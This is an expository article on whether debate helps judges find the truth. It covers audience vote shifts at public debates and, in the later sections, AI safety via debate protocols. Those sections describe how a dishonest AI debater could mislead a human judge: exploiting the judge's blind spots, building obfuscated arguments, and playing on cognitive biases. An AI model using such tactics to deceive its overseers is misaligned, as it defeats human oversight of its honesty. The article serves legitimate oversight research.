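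A survey at Harvard in March 2026 shows in more detail who changes their views. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk arguing that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, attendees chose among seven ranges of probability for an AI catastrophe. They also reported how much they had previously heard about the subject (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*).

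| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups had given similar estimates before the event. Whether people changed their estimate was significantly predicted by their familiarity with the subject, but not by their first estimate. This would be expected if people respond mainly to arguments they haven't heard before. But this was one event with one invited speaker, who was also an author of the survey, so the result may not carry over to a debate between two teams. The fall among experts came from only two people. Attendees also rated their familiarity after the event, when what they had just heard could have affected the rating.

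### Arguments that sound good

An argument can be new to an audience without being any good. Caplan suspects that the best way to gain votes is to appeal to social desirability bias, the tendency to favour opinions that sound admirable. He thinks the appeal works best when it makes a point that people rarely hear but like at once. If everyone has already thought of the point, the first vote will reflect it, and if it takes a long explanation, the audience won't follow. His example is telling young Democrats that immigration could hurt poor Americans.

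Caplan won the immigration debate that prompted these remarks, so he wasn't making excuses for a loss. His theory is still a suspicion, though, and the available evidence tests it only indirectly. Zhang and colleagues found that winners were more likely than losers to take up points their opponents had introduced during the discussion, usually to challenge them. A model that used how debaters handled their own and each other's points predicted the winner 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Predictions based on the number of words and turns were no better than chance. So audiences seem to reward engagement with the other side, which takes more than reciting attractive lines. But a challenge can impress an audience without being correct, and the study didn't check whether the challenges were correct.

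Being persuaded also differs from learning something. In Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, Noam Slonim, who worked on Project Debater, says that its audiences were also asked which side had better enriched their knowledge. The machine scored significantly higher on that question in almost all of its debates with humans.

### Voters who misreport their first vote

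A voter who wants to help a side can vote against it first and for it afterwards. This adds two votes to that side's margin even though the voter's opinion never changed. Epstein acknowledges that Soho Forum voters can do this. Before one debate on 8 December, the negative side proposed this tactic in a Substack post, and it then won by 2.43 points. In an audience of 200, three people following the advice would have been enough to produce that margin.

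Epstein had no real evidence that the post affected the result, since relatively few subscribers had read it and they may not have attended. The Soho Forum still labelled the result "open to question". Linking each person's two votes doesn't solve the problem, because a dishonest first vote followed by an honest second one looks like a change of mind.

Epstein also thinks that such voters tend to cancel each other out because both sides have them, but this is true only if both sides have the same number. If the same fraction *g* of each camp misreports its first vote, the motion appears to gain *g*(2*p* − 1), the reverse of the shift produced when equal fractions of each camp really switch sides. With 60 per cent support and one voter in 20 misreporting, the larger side seems to gain a percentage point. Strategic voting therefore can't explain the drift towards the smaller side unless that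 side's supporters do it more often.

### Missing votes and miscounts

Some people vote only once. About 180 people attended the Harvard event, of whom 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second, but only 89 answered both. Kestin and Soares based their main results on those 89. Comparing the two totals without matching the voters can make a change in who voted look like a change in opinion. Suppose 67 people vote for a motion and 33 against, and nobody changes their mind. If 15 supporters and 3 opponents skip the second vote, the result is 52 to 30, and support appears to fall from 67 per cent to 63.

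Something like this may have happened at the 2023 Munk debate. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, the voting system apparently broke down at the end and the organisers later asked for votes by email. How many people replied is unknown. The screen that night had shown a result of 61 to 39, a six-point gain for the sceptics, but one commenter thought this could have been a glitch or a small sample. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, written the following week, reported a gain of 4 per cent for the sceptics. The official figure of 3 is the one to use, but missing replies alone could have produced a shift of that size.

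The Munk Debates had trouble with electronic voting in 2018 too. Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, argued against the conservative commentator David Frum that the future of western politics is populist, not liberal. Support for the motion started at about 28 per cent, and the screen showed 57 per cent at the end, which seemed to be a huge win for Bannon.

HuffPost Canada (2018) reported that the operator had put up the wrong slide. The 57 per cent were people who had said earlier in the evening that they were open to changing their minds. The actual final vote was 28 to 72, almost the same as before the debate, so the result was a draw. Rudyard Griffiths, the chair, said this was the organisers' first real-time electronic vote after using paper ballots at previous debates. They issued a correction, but the false result had already spread. Global News added an editor's note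 to *Chanting protesters delay Toronto debate involving ex-Trump strategist Steve Bannon* (2018) because an earlier version had repeated it.

The supposed swing was large enough to be suspicious. If both camps had switched at the same rate, two-thirds of each would have had to change sides to produce it. People's stated willingness to change their minds is also a poor guide to how votes shift. In 2023, 92 per cent of the Munk audience said they were willing, but the net swing was three points.

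### Do the shifts last?

The second vote usually takes place within minutes of the closing statements, when people have had little time to think. A reader of Overcoming Bias argued that the audience is mostly confused then, and votes for the side whose arguments come to mind most easily. If the debaters are equally good, which side's arguments come to mind may depend on how long each debater spoke. The reader proposed asking the audience again a week or a month later.

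Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, did measure opinions again later, though they studied people who argued rather than people who listened. They had 203 students, mostly at university, defend either their own position or the opposite one on a divisive policy issue. Some debated a peer in an anonymous chat and others only wrote out their arguments. Students who debated for the opposite side moved towards it by about half a standard deviation, and those who wrote for it moved by about nine-tenths. Two to six weeks later the changes were smaller but still there. Whether the judges thought a student had won made no difference to how much that student's position changed. Constructing a case they disagreed with probably left a deeper impression on these students than hearing someone else make it would have.

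Research on other kinds of persuasion gives mixed results. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* describes an experiment in which a favourable news story raised support for regulating hog farms by 24.1 percentage points compared with a story against it. Three weeks later the difference was 25.2 points. In other experiments, researchers could no longer detect an effect at the follow-up. Le Pennec and Pons found that televised election debates had no significant effect on which candidate people chose, but viewers of those debates may have followed the candidates for months.

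None of these studies polled the audience of an Oxford-style debate again after a few weeks. A series that already collects votes by phone could send the same question a month later and compare the answers of people who switched with those of people who did not.

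## When does a change of mind show that the winning side is right?

An audience can honestly and permanently change its mind from a right answer to a wrong one. This can happen even when the organiser counts every vote correctly and finds that the new opinions have lasted a year. Whether a change of mind is evidence that the winning side is right depends largely on how much of the argument the listeners could check.

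### Persuasion and demonstration

Suppose two people disagree about whether 8,051 is prime. Ann says it is, and points out that 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 all fail to divide it. Ben says it isn't, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. Ann is right about those six numbers, and a listener might well believe her conclusion, but it is wrong. Anyone who can multiply can confirm Ben's answer without trusting him.

Ben has given a demonstration, which is an argument the listener can check, while Ann's argument can only persuade. If a listener does the multiplication and then sides with Ben, that change of mind is very good evidence that he is right. If a listener sides with him because he sounds confident, it is much weaker evidence, but the vote is the same in both cases.

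In 1986 the psychologists Laughlin and Ellis set out four conditions for an answer to be demonstrable in a group:

1. The members share a system of reasoning, such as arithmetic.
2. They have enough information to solve the problem within that system.
3. Members who haven't found the answer can recognise it when someone else proposes it.
4. A member who has found it is able and motivated to show the others that it is correct.

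The question about 8,051 meets all of these if the listeners know arithmetic. Most public motions don't, because people can agree on the facts and still disagree about goals. For example, they can agree on every fact about preschool subsidies and disagree about what the money should be for. When an AI system knows far more than its judge, the main doubt is whether the judge can recognise a correct answer.

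People in ordinary groups may also lack the motivation to give the right answer. In the University of Kansas's *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (2022), the business researcher Nate Meikle notes that an employee may want to please the boss more than to get the right answer. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, some people gave an answer they could see was wrong because everyone else in the group had given it. Debate addresses this by rewarding the debater who convinces the judge, which gives a debater with the right answer a reason to show that it is right. But the same reward gives the opponent an equally strong reason to hide that their own answer is wrong.

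### When one correct member convinces the rest

Psychologists say that "truth wins" when a group reaches the right answer as long as one member finds it. According to *The more the merrier?*, this tends to happen on problems where people who failed to find the solution can still recognise it. When they can't, the majority may stay wrong even after someone tells them the answer. The article also describes experiments in which groups of three did better than individuals at arithmetic logic, and others in which groups beat even the best individuals at working out codes that matched letters to numbers.

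The speaker's confidence doesn't seem to explain these results. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children’s preference for small group discussion* reviews research on group problem-solving and reports that the strength of the argument predicts whether a mistaken majority changes its mind, but the speaker's confidence and simply stating the correct answer do not.

One correct member does not always convince a group, though. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with four people working separately on problems that required working out a rule from evidence. If one correct member could always convince the rest, the groups should have done at least as well as the best of the four individuals. They matched the best individual at rejecting implausible rules, but only the second-best at finding the correct rule.

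A likely reason for the difference is that one counterexample shows that a rule is wrong, while several rules may fit all the examples seen so far. So a member can show the others that a rule is wrong by pointing to a counterexample, but the member with the correct rule can't prove it to them. In a debate, this would make it easier to give a judge a good reason to change their mind by exposing a mistake than by proving an answer correct.

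Groups can also reach complete agreement without anyone demonstrating anything. *Voting, deliberation and truth* models a group whose members vote and then revise their beliefs in light of one another's votes. All members are equally reliable, and each is more likely to be right than wrong. The paper proves that everyone eventually becomes certain of the first-round majority's answer, whether it is right or wrong. In a group of 11 whose members are each independently right 60 per cent of the time, the first majority is wrong about one time in four.

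The members of such a group change their minds for a sensible reason, since the majority is usually right. But their final agreement adds no information to the first vote. Someone who saw the group move from 6–5 to 11–0 should be no more confident in the answer than after the first vote.

*Basic Concepts In Group Problem Solving* (Laughlin, 2011) brings together experiments on cooperative groups and concentrates on tasks with demonstrably correct solutions. Group members who had the wrong answer could drop it without losing anything, whereas debaters are rewarded for continuing to defend theirs. The finding that "truth wins" in cooperative groups may therefore not hold in debate.

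### Corrections and corruptions

When judges must choose between two answers, three numbers determine how a debate affects their accuracy. The initial accuracy, *a*, is the share of judges who start out right. The correction rate, *c*, is the share of initially wrong judges who end up right. The corruption rate, *k*, is the share of initially right judges who end up wrong.

After the debate, the judges with the right answer are those who had it and kept it, plus those who were wrong and switched. Their share is

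*a*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

Subtracting *a*, the share who were right at the start, gives the change in accuracy:

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

Suppose 40 of 100 judges start out right, and the debate moves 40 per cent of the wrong judges to the right answer and 20 per cent of the right judges to the wrong one. The share of judges who are right rises by 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.24 − 0.08 = 0.16, or 16 percentage points.

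| | Ended right | Ended wrong | Before the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started right | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Started wrong | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| After the debate | 56 | 44 | 100 |

The same rates can lower accuracy when more judges start out right. If 80 of the 100 had started out right, the debate would have corrected 8 of the 20 who were wrong and corrupted 16 of the 80 who were right, so accuracy would have fallen from 80 to 72 per cent. In general, accuracy rises only if *a*, the share of judges who start out right, is less than *c*/(*c* + *k*), where *c* is the correction rate and *k* the corruption rate. A debate that corrects at twice the rate it corrupts therefore raises accuracy if fewer than two-thirds of judges start out right, and lowers it if more do.

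A rise in accuracy may not mean that the arguments favoured the truth, either. If the 100 judges ignored the debate and tossed coins, the correction and corruption rates would both average 50 per cent, and accuracy would rise from 40 to 50 per cent on average. Equal switching produces the same drift towards an even split in audiences. To find out whether judges are telling right from wrong, one has to compare the correction rate with the corruption rate. A gain of 16 points from the same start could also come from correcting 60 per cent of the wrong judges and corrupting 50 per cent of the right ones, which is not much better than tossing coins.

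Demonstrations have a great advantage here because a false answer has no correct demonstration. Judges who check every step should therefore hardly ever give up a right answer for a wrong one. If the corruption rate is zero, the change in accuracy is (1 − *a*)*c*, which can't be negative whatever the judges' initial accuracy. In practice, people make mistakes when checking, and an argument may have steps they can't check.

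### The same shift towards truth and away from it

For someone who doesn't know the right answer, even a complete record of who changed their vote can't show whether a debate helped.

Two hypothetical debates each have an audience of 100. The motion in the first is that Venus is hotter than Mercury, which is true. The motion in the second is that northern summers are warm because the Earth is then closest to the Sun, which is false, since the Earth is closest in early January. In both debates, 40 people support the motion at the start and 60 oppose it. Then 24 opponents and 8 supporters switch sides, so both votes end at 56 to 44 in favor.

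| | Venus (true) | Summer (false) |
|---|---|---|
| For the motion, before and after | 40, then 56 | 40, then 56 |
| Right answer, before and after | 40, then 56 | 60, then 44 |
| Correction rate | 24 of 60 (40%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Corruption rate | 8 of 40 (20%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |

The side in favour gained 16 points and won in each debate. Accuracy rose by 16 points in the debate about Venus and fell by 16 in the debate about summer. An organiser who knew no astronomy could not tell from the votes which debate had misled the audience.

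A shift can still be evidence if true sides gain votes more often than false ones do. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the motion is true after seeing the shift = odds before × P(shift | motion true) / P(shift | motion false).

Suppose that in debates where exactly one side is right, that side gains votes 70 per cent of the time, whether it argues for or against the motion. Someone who thinks the motion is as likely to be true as false should give it a 70 per cent chance after seeing it gain votes. Someone who gave it a 10 per cent chance should go up to only about 21 per cent. If the wrong side gains votes just as often as the right side, a shift is no evidence of which side is right, however large it is.

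The starting vote matters too. The side that starts behind tends to gain, and an unexpected shift can be better evidence than an expected one. Suppose each side is equally likely to be right, and the smaller side gains in 90 per cent of the debates where it is right and in 80 per cent of those where it is wrong. A gain for the smaller side then raises its chance of being right to only 53 per cent, while a gain for the larger side, which is less common, raises that side's chance to 67 per cent.

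These percentages are invented. Experiments with AI debaters can measure the real ones because the questions have known answers. Motions in public debates seldom have known answers, so researchers have instead compared what winners and losers said.

### What winners say

Zhang and colleagues measured how each side handled the other's ideas in Intelligence Squared debates. They picked out the words that one team used much more than the other in the opening statements. In the debate about whether millennials stand a chance, "debt" and "boomer" were typical of the side in favour and "volunteer" and "economy" of the side against. They then counted how much of the discussion each team spent on its own words and on its opponents'.

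Both teams talked less about their own opening points once the discussion began. The drop was slightly larger for the eventual winners, but that difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.08). The clearer difference was that winners took up more of the points their opponents introduced. The researchers counted a word as such a point if one side brought it up for the first time during the discussion and the other side then used it at least twice.

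Three annotators looked at 50 of these words to see what debaters did with them. The other side challenged the point in 26 cases and supported it in 7, and 4 cases were unclear. The annotators decided that the remaining 13 words weren't valid discussion points, often because the speakers were using the same word for different ideas. A method that follows single words will make such mistakes.

The best version of the model predicted the winner 65 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. For each of the 105 debates, the researchers fitted the model to all the others and then predicted the winner of the one left out. Laughter and applause predicted the winner 60 per cent of the time, so they were no better a guide than the way the debaters handled each other's points.

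In the millennials debate, one reply challenged a point without refuting it. The side against the motion said that young people had an advantage with social media because they were "digital natives". The side in favour replied that members of Generation X had founded the companies that made them digital natives. Even if that is true, millennials could still have the advantage. The method counts the reply as engagement with an opponent's point, and an audience may well do the same.

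*Winning on the Merits* tried to separate the strength of a side's content from its style of speaking. The study used 118 debates from the same series, and a program divided each into about 14 topics. The researchers measured features of the language, such as pronouns, questions, numbers and emotional words. Their model also gave each topic a hidden label, strong or weak, for each side. In a debate on the death penalty, for example, the execution of innocent people might be a strong topic for abolitionists and a weak one for their opponents.

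The model inferred these labels during training, without anyone supplying them. It started with an initial guess, then adjusted the labels and the weights on the language features together to fit the results of the training debates. For a new debate, it inferred the labels from the language alone and then predicted the winner.

With the labels, the model was right in 73.7 per cent of the 118 debates, compared with 66.1 per cent for language features alone, a difference of nine debates. The higher figure was the best result from eight versions of the model. A version that started with random labels got 67.8 per cent, two debates more than language features alone. The researchers found no significant difference between versions with different starting labels, so the labels could help less than the best result suggests.

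More convincing support comes from three annotators who read arguments from 20 debates without knowing who had won, and judged which topics were strong for each side. They rated 44.4 per cent of the winners' topics as strong, against 30.1 per cent of the losers'. This suggests that audiences respond to something in the arguments that other readers can also see. However, the annotators agreed only weakly (0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and they rated only topics that at least two of them found coherent.

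"Strength" in this study means the power to persuade. The model estimated it from who won, and the annotators judged how strong the arguments seemed. Neither checked whether the arguments were true. The researchers suggest that the gory details of a murder could be a strong topic for supporters of the death penalty. Those details may win votes, but they are little evidence of whether the death penalty deters murder or how often courts convict the innocent. The study gives some evidence that content matters as well as style, but persuasive content can be misleading.

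### Learning from the side that lost

In 2019, IBM's Project Debater and Harish Natarajan held a debate about preschool in San Francisco, with 15 minutes each to prepare. The audience answered two different questions about the debate.

Felix's *Should we subsidise pre-schools?* (2019) reports that support fell from 79 to 62 per cent and opposition rose from 13 to 30. The starting figures match those that IBM's researchers published, and Synced (2019) also reports the rise from 13 to 30. Natarajan won by a wide margin, but when asked who had better enriched their knowledge, 58 per cent of the audience chose the machine and 20 per cent chose Natarajan.

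One news report, Government Technology's *Human Bests IBM’s Project Debater AI in Public Showdown*, states instead that observers found Natarajan more informative. This is probably a mistake, because Carville and Kahn (2019), in *IBM’s AI ‘Miss Debater’ Was Strong on Facts, Short on Emotion*, agree with Felix and Synced that spectators chose the machine.

The audience could learn from one side and still rationally vote for the other. Project Debater cited research showing that preschool improves health and income and reduces crime. Natarajan argued that the subsidies would go largely to middle-class families who already used preschools, and that other programmes would do more good. Someone could learn a great deal about the benefits of preschool from the machine, accept all of it, and still decide that the money would be better spent elsewhere.

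Delivery may have helped Natarajan too. Carville and Kahn thought a human's biggest advantage was being able to speak with emotion and vary tone and pace. The starting vote also helped him. If 26 per cent of each camp had switched sides and the number of undecided voters had stayed the same, the totals would have moved from 79 and 13 to 62 and 30, as they did. The vote therefore doesn't establish that Natarajan was more persuasive, let alone that he was right about preschool.

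Asking people which side was more informative measures only what they think they have learned, not which side was right. Slonim (2019), in *Project Debater*, a set of slides about the system, lists things that can go wrong in such a machine's speeches. One example is a warning that global warming will bring the "malaria virus" to hilly areas. Malaria is caused by a parasite, and a listener who didn't know this could leave feeling better informed while believing something false.

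Slonim and colleagues wrote that there is no single agreed measure of who has won a debate. To test their debating system more widely, they asked crowd workers to read speeches on 78 motions and rate whether the speaker had given a decent performance. The average rating was at least 4 out of 5 for 50 of the motions. This method avoids the problem of a lopsided starting vote, but it measures how good the speeches seemed, not which side was right.

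### Hearing only one side

Natarajan's audience at least heard a reply to each speech. People who hear only one side often know there is another and could allow for it. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) tested whether they do in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*.

In one experiment, 137 students read short descriptions of six legal disputes. In one dispute, a union representative sued a drugstore for false arrest after the manager had him handcuffed for talking to employees on the shop floor. Some students read both sides' arguments and voted for one side. The rest read only the background, or the background and one side's arguments. All of them predicted how many of 20 jurors who had read both sides had voted for the plaintiff.

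The researchers made the task as easy as they could. They told students repeatedly that the jurors had seen more than the students had. The arguments added no facts to the background, and the other side's arguments were fairly easy to guess.

Students who read only one side still leaned towards it. They predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff after reading only the plaintiff's arguments, and 9.5 after reading only the defendant's. Those who read both predicted 11.3. In another experiment, 203 students watched actors deliver longer arguments on video, and the gap between the two one-sided groups was about 5 votes, compared with about 3 in the first.

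The students also gave a range that they were 90 per cent sure contained the actual number of votes. Those who had read only one side gave narrower ranges, so they were more confident than those who had read both, but their predictions were no more accurate. The average error was 18 percentage points for students who had read both sides, 18 for those who had read only the defendant's arguments, and 22 for those who had read only the plaintiff's. A consistent story apparently makes people feel sure even when they know they have read only one side.

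This is a problem for anyone who relies on a single adviser. If people move towards whichever side they hear, a true case and a false one produce much the same shift, so under Bayes' rule the shift is weak evidence of who is right. The students' shifts also conflict with the principle that a rational listener's expected shift is zero, since the students could have predicted which way the arguments would push them.

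Reading only one side's arguments biased people most when both sides had strong and about equally persuasive arguments, which is when a listener has most to gain from hearing the reply. The bias was smaller when one side was clearly stronger.

In these experiments, accuracy meant how well the students predicted other people's votes, so they could have misjudged what would convince a jury and still been right about who deserved to win. But a person who underestimates how much the missing arguments would sway others may well also underestimate how much those arguments should count.

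In an experiment with another 149 students, Brenner and colleagues reduced the bias by asking some of them to rate how strong they expected the other side's arguments to be before making their prediction. The gap between the predictions of those who had read the plaintiff's arguments and those who had read the defendant's fell from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, these students expected the missing arguments to be only slightly weaker than the ones they had read, so the bias seems to have arisen mainly because people didn't think about the other side unless asked. Of the students who gave ratings, 60 per cent thought they would have been more confident if they had read both sides, but in the earlier experiments students who had read both sides were less confident.

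## Why should the true side have an advantage, and when could it lose it?

People who hear only one side move towards it whether or not it is right. Adding an opponent helps a judge find the truth only if a false answer is easier to attack than a true one. Irving and colleagues argued that it is, because a liar has to defend every claim the false answer rests on, while the opponent needs to refute only one.

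### One false step is enough

Suppose Alice tells a judge that there are 19 prime numbers from 1 to 64. There are really 18, but the judge has time to test only one number. Under the rules, Alice must split the range in half and give a count for each half. The two counts must add up to 19, so at least one of them is false. Bob points to a false one, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number.

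| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count | Half that Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 | 11 + 8 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 | 4 + 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 | 2 + 2 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 | 49–50 |
| 49–50 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 | 49 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up and then tests 49, which is 7 × 7, so Alice loses. Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but her total required her to include one. If she had said 18, all her later counts could also have been true, and Bob would have had no false claim to point to.

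Irving and colleagues describe this procedure for counting the primes up to a very large number. Doubling the range adds one round, so a dispute about the numbers up to a trillion takes about 40 rounds. They picture the reasons for an answer as a tree in which claims rest on sub-claims. A debate follows one path down the tree. If both debaters choose the path as well as they can, the result at the end is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a beginner at Go can't evaluate a professional's opening move but can count the score when the game is over.

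For the true side to have an advantage, one refuted point has to decide the debate. In ordinary debating, a speaker can lose one argument and still win on the others. Irving and colleagues worried that a judge in an AI debate might also forgive a misleading point because another one was moving.

### What a limited judge can settle

The formal version of the argument replaces the judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The problems that such a program can solve alone form the class P. If a debater may suggest an answer for the program to check, the class becomes NP. It includes very large sudoku puzzles, which are hard to solve but easy to check. If an opponent may then reply, Alice wins when

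∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

Here *q* is the question and *H* is the judge's verdict, where 1 means Alice is right. In words, there is a statement *x* that wins against every reply *y* Bob could make. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and "every". Irving and colleagues showed that if the number of statements can also grow polynomially, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

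The judge also has to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted how many bits of the debate and the question a judge must look at. In their cross-examination method, one debater writes out a computation, and the other points to a step whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads which step was chosen and checks only that one. For a computation of *m* simple steps, this takes at most log₂ *m* + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. They proved that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

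These results depend on several assumptions about the debaters and the judge:

- Both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds a false sub-claim if there is one.
- The debaters can't fake the evidence they reveal. Debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever shows the coin.
- The question breaks down into steps, and the judge can check the last one.
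- The judge never makes a mistake.

Irving and colleagues called the PSPACE result an analogy and didn't expect real systems to match it. They also gave cases where the method might fail. If a simulation involves chance at every step, Alice could choose outcomes that are each plausible but add up to something extremely unlikely, and Bob would have no single false step to point to. Another case is a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. The judge might still see that a conclusion follows from premises both debaters accept, but might also miss a step that only looks logical.

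### The digit experiment

The 2018 paper includes a small experiment in which the debaters could play almost perfectly. Two programs saw a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of such images, and one named the right digit while the other named a wrong one. The judge, a small neural network, couldn't see the image. The programs took turns revealing single pixels, four or six in all, and the judge chose the digit that better fitted them. The programs picked their pixels by searching through possible continuations of the game, so they needed no training.

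The researchers had trained the judge to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels. They also tried a version in which the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge's best guess was any wrong digit.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest side wins, liar not committed | Honest side wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
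| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The committed liar had an advantage too, because the researchers ran the game for all nine wrong digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine succeeded. Even so, the honest side won far more often than the judge was right when shown random pixels. Much of that improvement came from making the liar commit, which is a good reason to have debaters state their answers first.

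Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and passing off a 5 as an 8 was particularly easy. The rules allowed debaters to reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest side couldn't point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had a stroke. The honest side can lose if the rules prevent it from showing the refutation. The debaters couldn't lie about the pixels, which makes the game easier to judge than a debate in words.

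### Flaws that nobody can find

Earlier, Ben refuted the claim that 8,051 is prime by giving its factors, 83 and 97. If the number had 600 digits and two very large prime factors, he might have had no way to find them. He could use a quick calculation called the Miller–Rabin test to learn that the number isn't prime, but not what its factors are.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that a product of two large primes is itself prime. She divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these sub-claims is false, but to say which, he would have to factor the number, and RSA encryption relies on that being infeasible. Whichever interval he picks, Alice's claim about it is probably true.

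In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments known to contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. Such arguments arose unplanned in debate experiments. The judge can't simply reject every argument in which the opposing debater fails to find a flaw, because that debater would also fail to find one in a correct argument.

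One solution is to make Alice write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to check any part of it. For example, a program that writes software would have to document why every piece of its code works. But this requires much of the work that debate was meant to avoid.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, instead changed what Bob has to do:

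1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her case into sub-claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities that the sub-claims are true.
3. Alice chooses a sub-claim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen sub-claim, until they reach one that the human judge can decide.

Alice gets a larger reward the further off Bob's probability is, but only if she correctly says whether it is too high or too low. The protocol measures the error against Bob's own estimates in the next round, or against the judge's answer in the last round.

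Bob no longer has to find the flaw, only to estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true. Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each one a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, in which case Bob is wrong by only ten percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he will be wrong by at most one point. Alice can gain much more only if she knows where Bob has made a larger mistake.

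The guarantee has two parts. Let *d* be the number of levels in the argument and ρ a measure of how sensitive its conclusions are to errors in the sub-claims. An honest Alice who can answer all the sub-claims earns an average of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on nearly all questions, whatever Bob does. And for any strategy Alice might use, Bob has a reply that limits her average earnings to

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

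where η is an error that Bob can reduce by using more computing power. If η is small enough, Alice has to answer nearly every question correctly to earn as much as an honest debater.

Bob's strategy is supposed to need computing power comparable to Alice's, but the bound allows it to need far more. The bound includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims in each split, so with ten sub-claims the factor is about a billion. A trained model might need much less than the strategy constructed in the proof, though the theorem doesn't establish this.

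### True arguments that are too delicate

The guarantee for an honest Alice also requires the way she splits her argument into sub-claims to be stable. A split is ρ-stable if changing each sub-claim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies are favourable, one wrong study among those 50 would overturn the majority, so ρ is 50.

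An honest Alice can lose with an argument as delicate as the second one. Bob can slightly lower his probabilities for many sub-claims and make the conclusion look doubtful, without being wrong enough about any one of them for her to benefit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this loss because a false argument fails even when it is unstable. They think it is reasonable to require stability of arguments built on fuzzy human judgments. The requirement suits questions with many pieces of evidence, as in medicine or law, better than a long proof in which every step must hold.

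An earlier preprint defined the stability condition incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who found and fixed the error are now co-authors.

Two of those three, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, led the work on a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). It lets Bob object directly that Alice's split is too sensitive. If he shows that it is, she loses. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim for them to pursue.

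Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, but fewer than half really do. She must be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of the papers she listed as supporting the claim. If Bob picks a paper from her list at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a lie. With three such levels, his chance of catching her in a single debate is at least one in 64, so about 290 debates would catch her with 99 per cent probability. If each level had 99 papers or other sub-claims, checking everything at the bottom level would take nearly a million checks.

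In the earlier protocol, Bob's best reply depends on Alice's strategy, and the guarantee against dishonesty holds only on average over many questions. In the new protocol, following the rules honestly is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgment only as a source of answers. To handle delicate arguments, researchers would therefore have to assume more about how human judgments are structured, not just change the rules of the debate.

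### A judge with blind spots

All these protocols rely on the judge to get the last step right. In the prime-counting debate, a judge who is right about 98 per cent of the numbers can still get every debate wrong. Suppose the judge thinks 57 is prime, although it is 3 × 19, and is right about the other 63 numbers. Alice can again claim that there are 19 primes and always put the extra one in the half that contains 57. Bob correctly points to the false count each time, but the debate ends at 57 and the judge decides for Alice. If Alice had honestly said 18, a dishonest Bob could have led the debate to 57 and won.

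Asking the judge several times and taking the majority answer helps with random mistakes but not with a mistake the judge makes every time. Cross-examination also makes each mistake more serious, because the verdict depends on a single step.

Experiments suggest that people make systematic mistakes of this kind. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges sided with a debater whose arguments exploited a cognitive bias in 121 of 196 judgments. Only 13 of 194 written explanations mentioned a bias, and 8 of those 13 judges still sided with the biased debater. Debate relies on the opponent to point out such tricks, so it is worrying that noticing them doesn't seem to have protected these judges, though 13 is a very small group.

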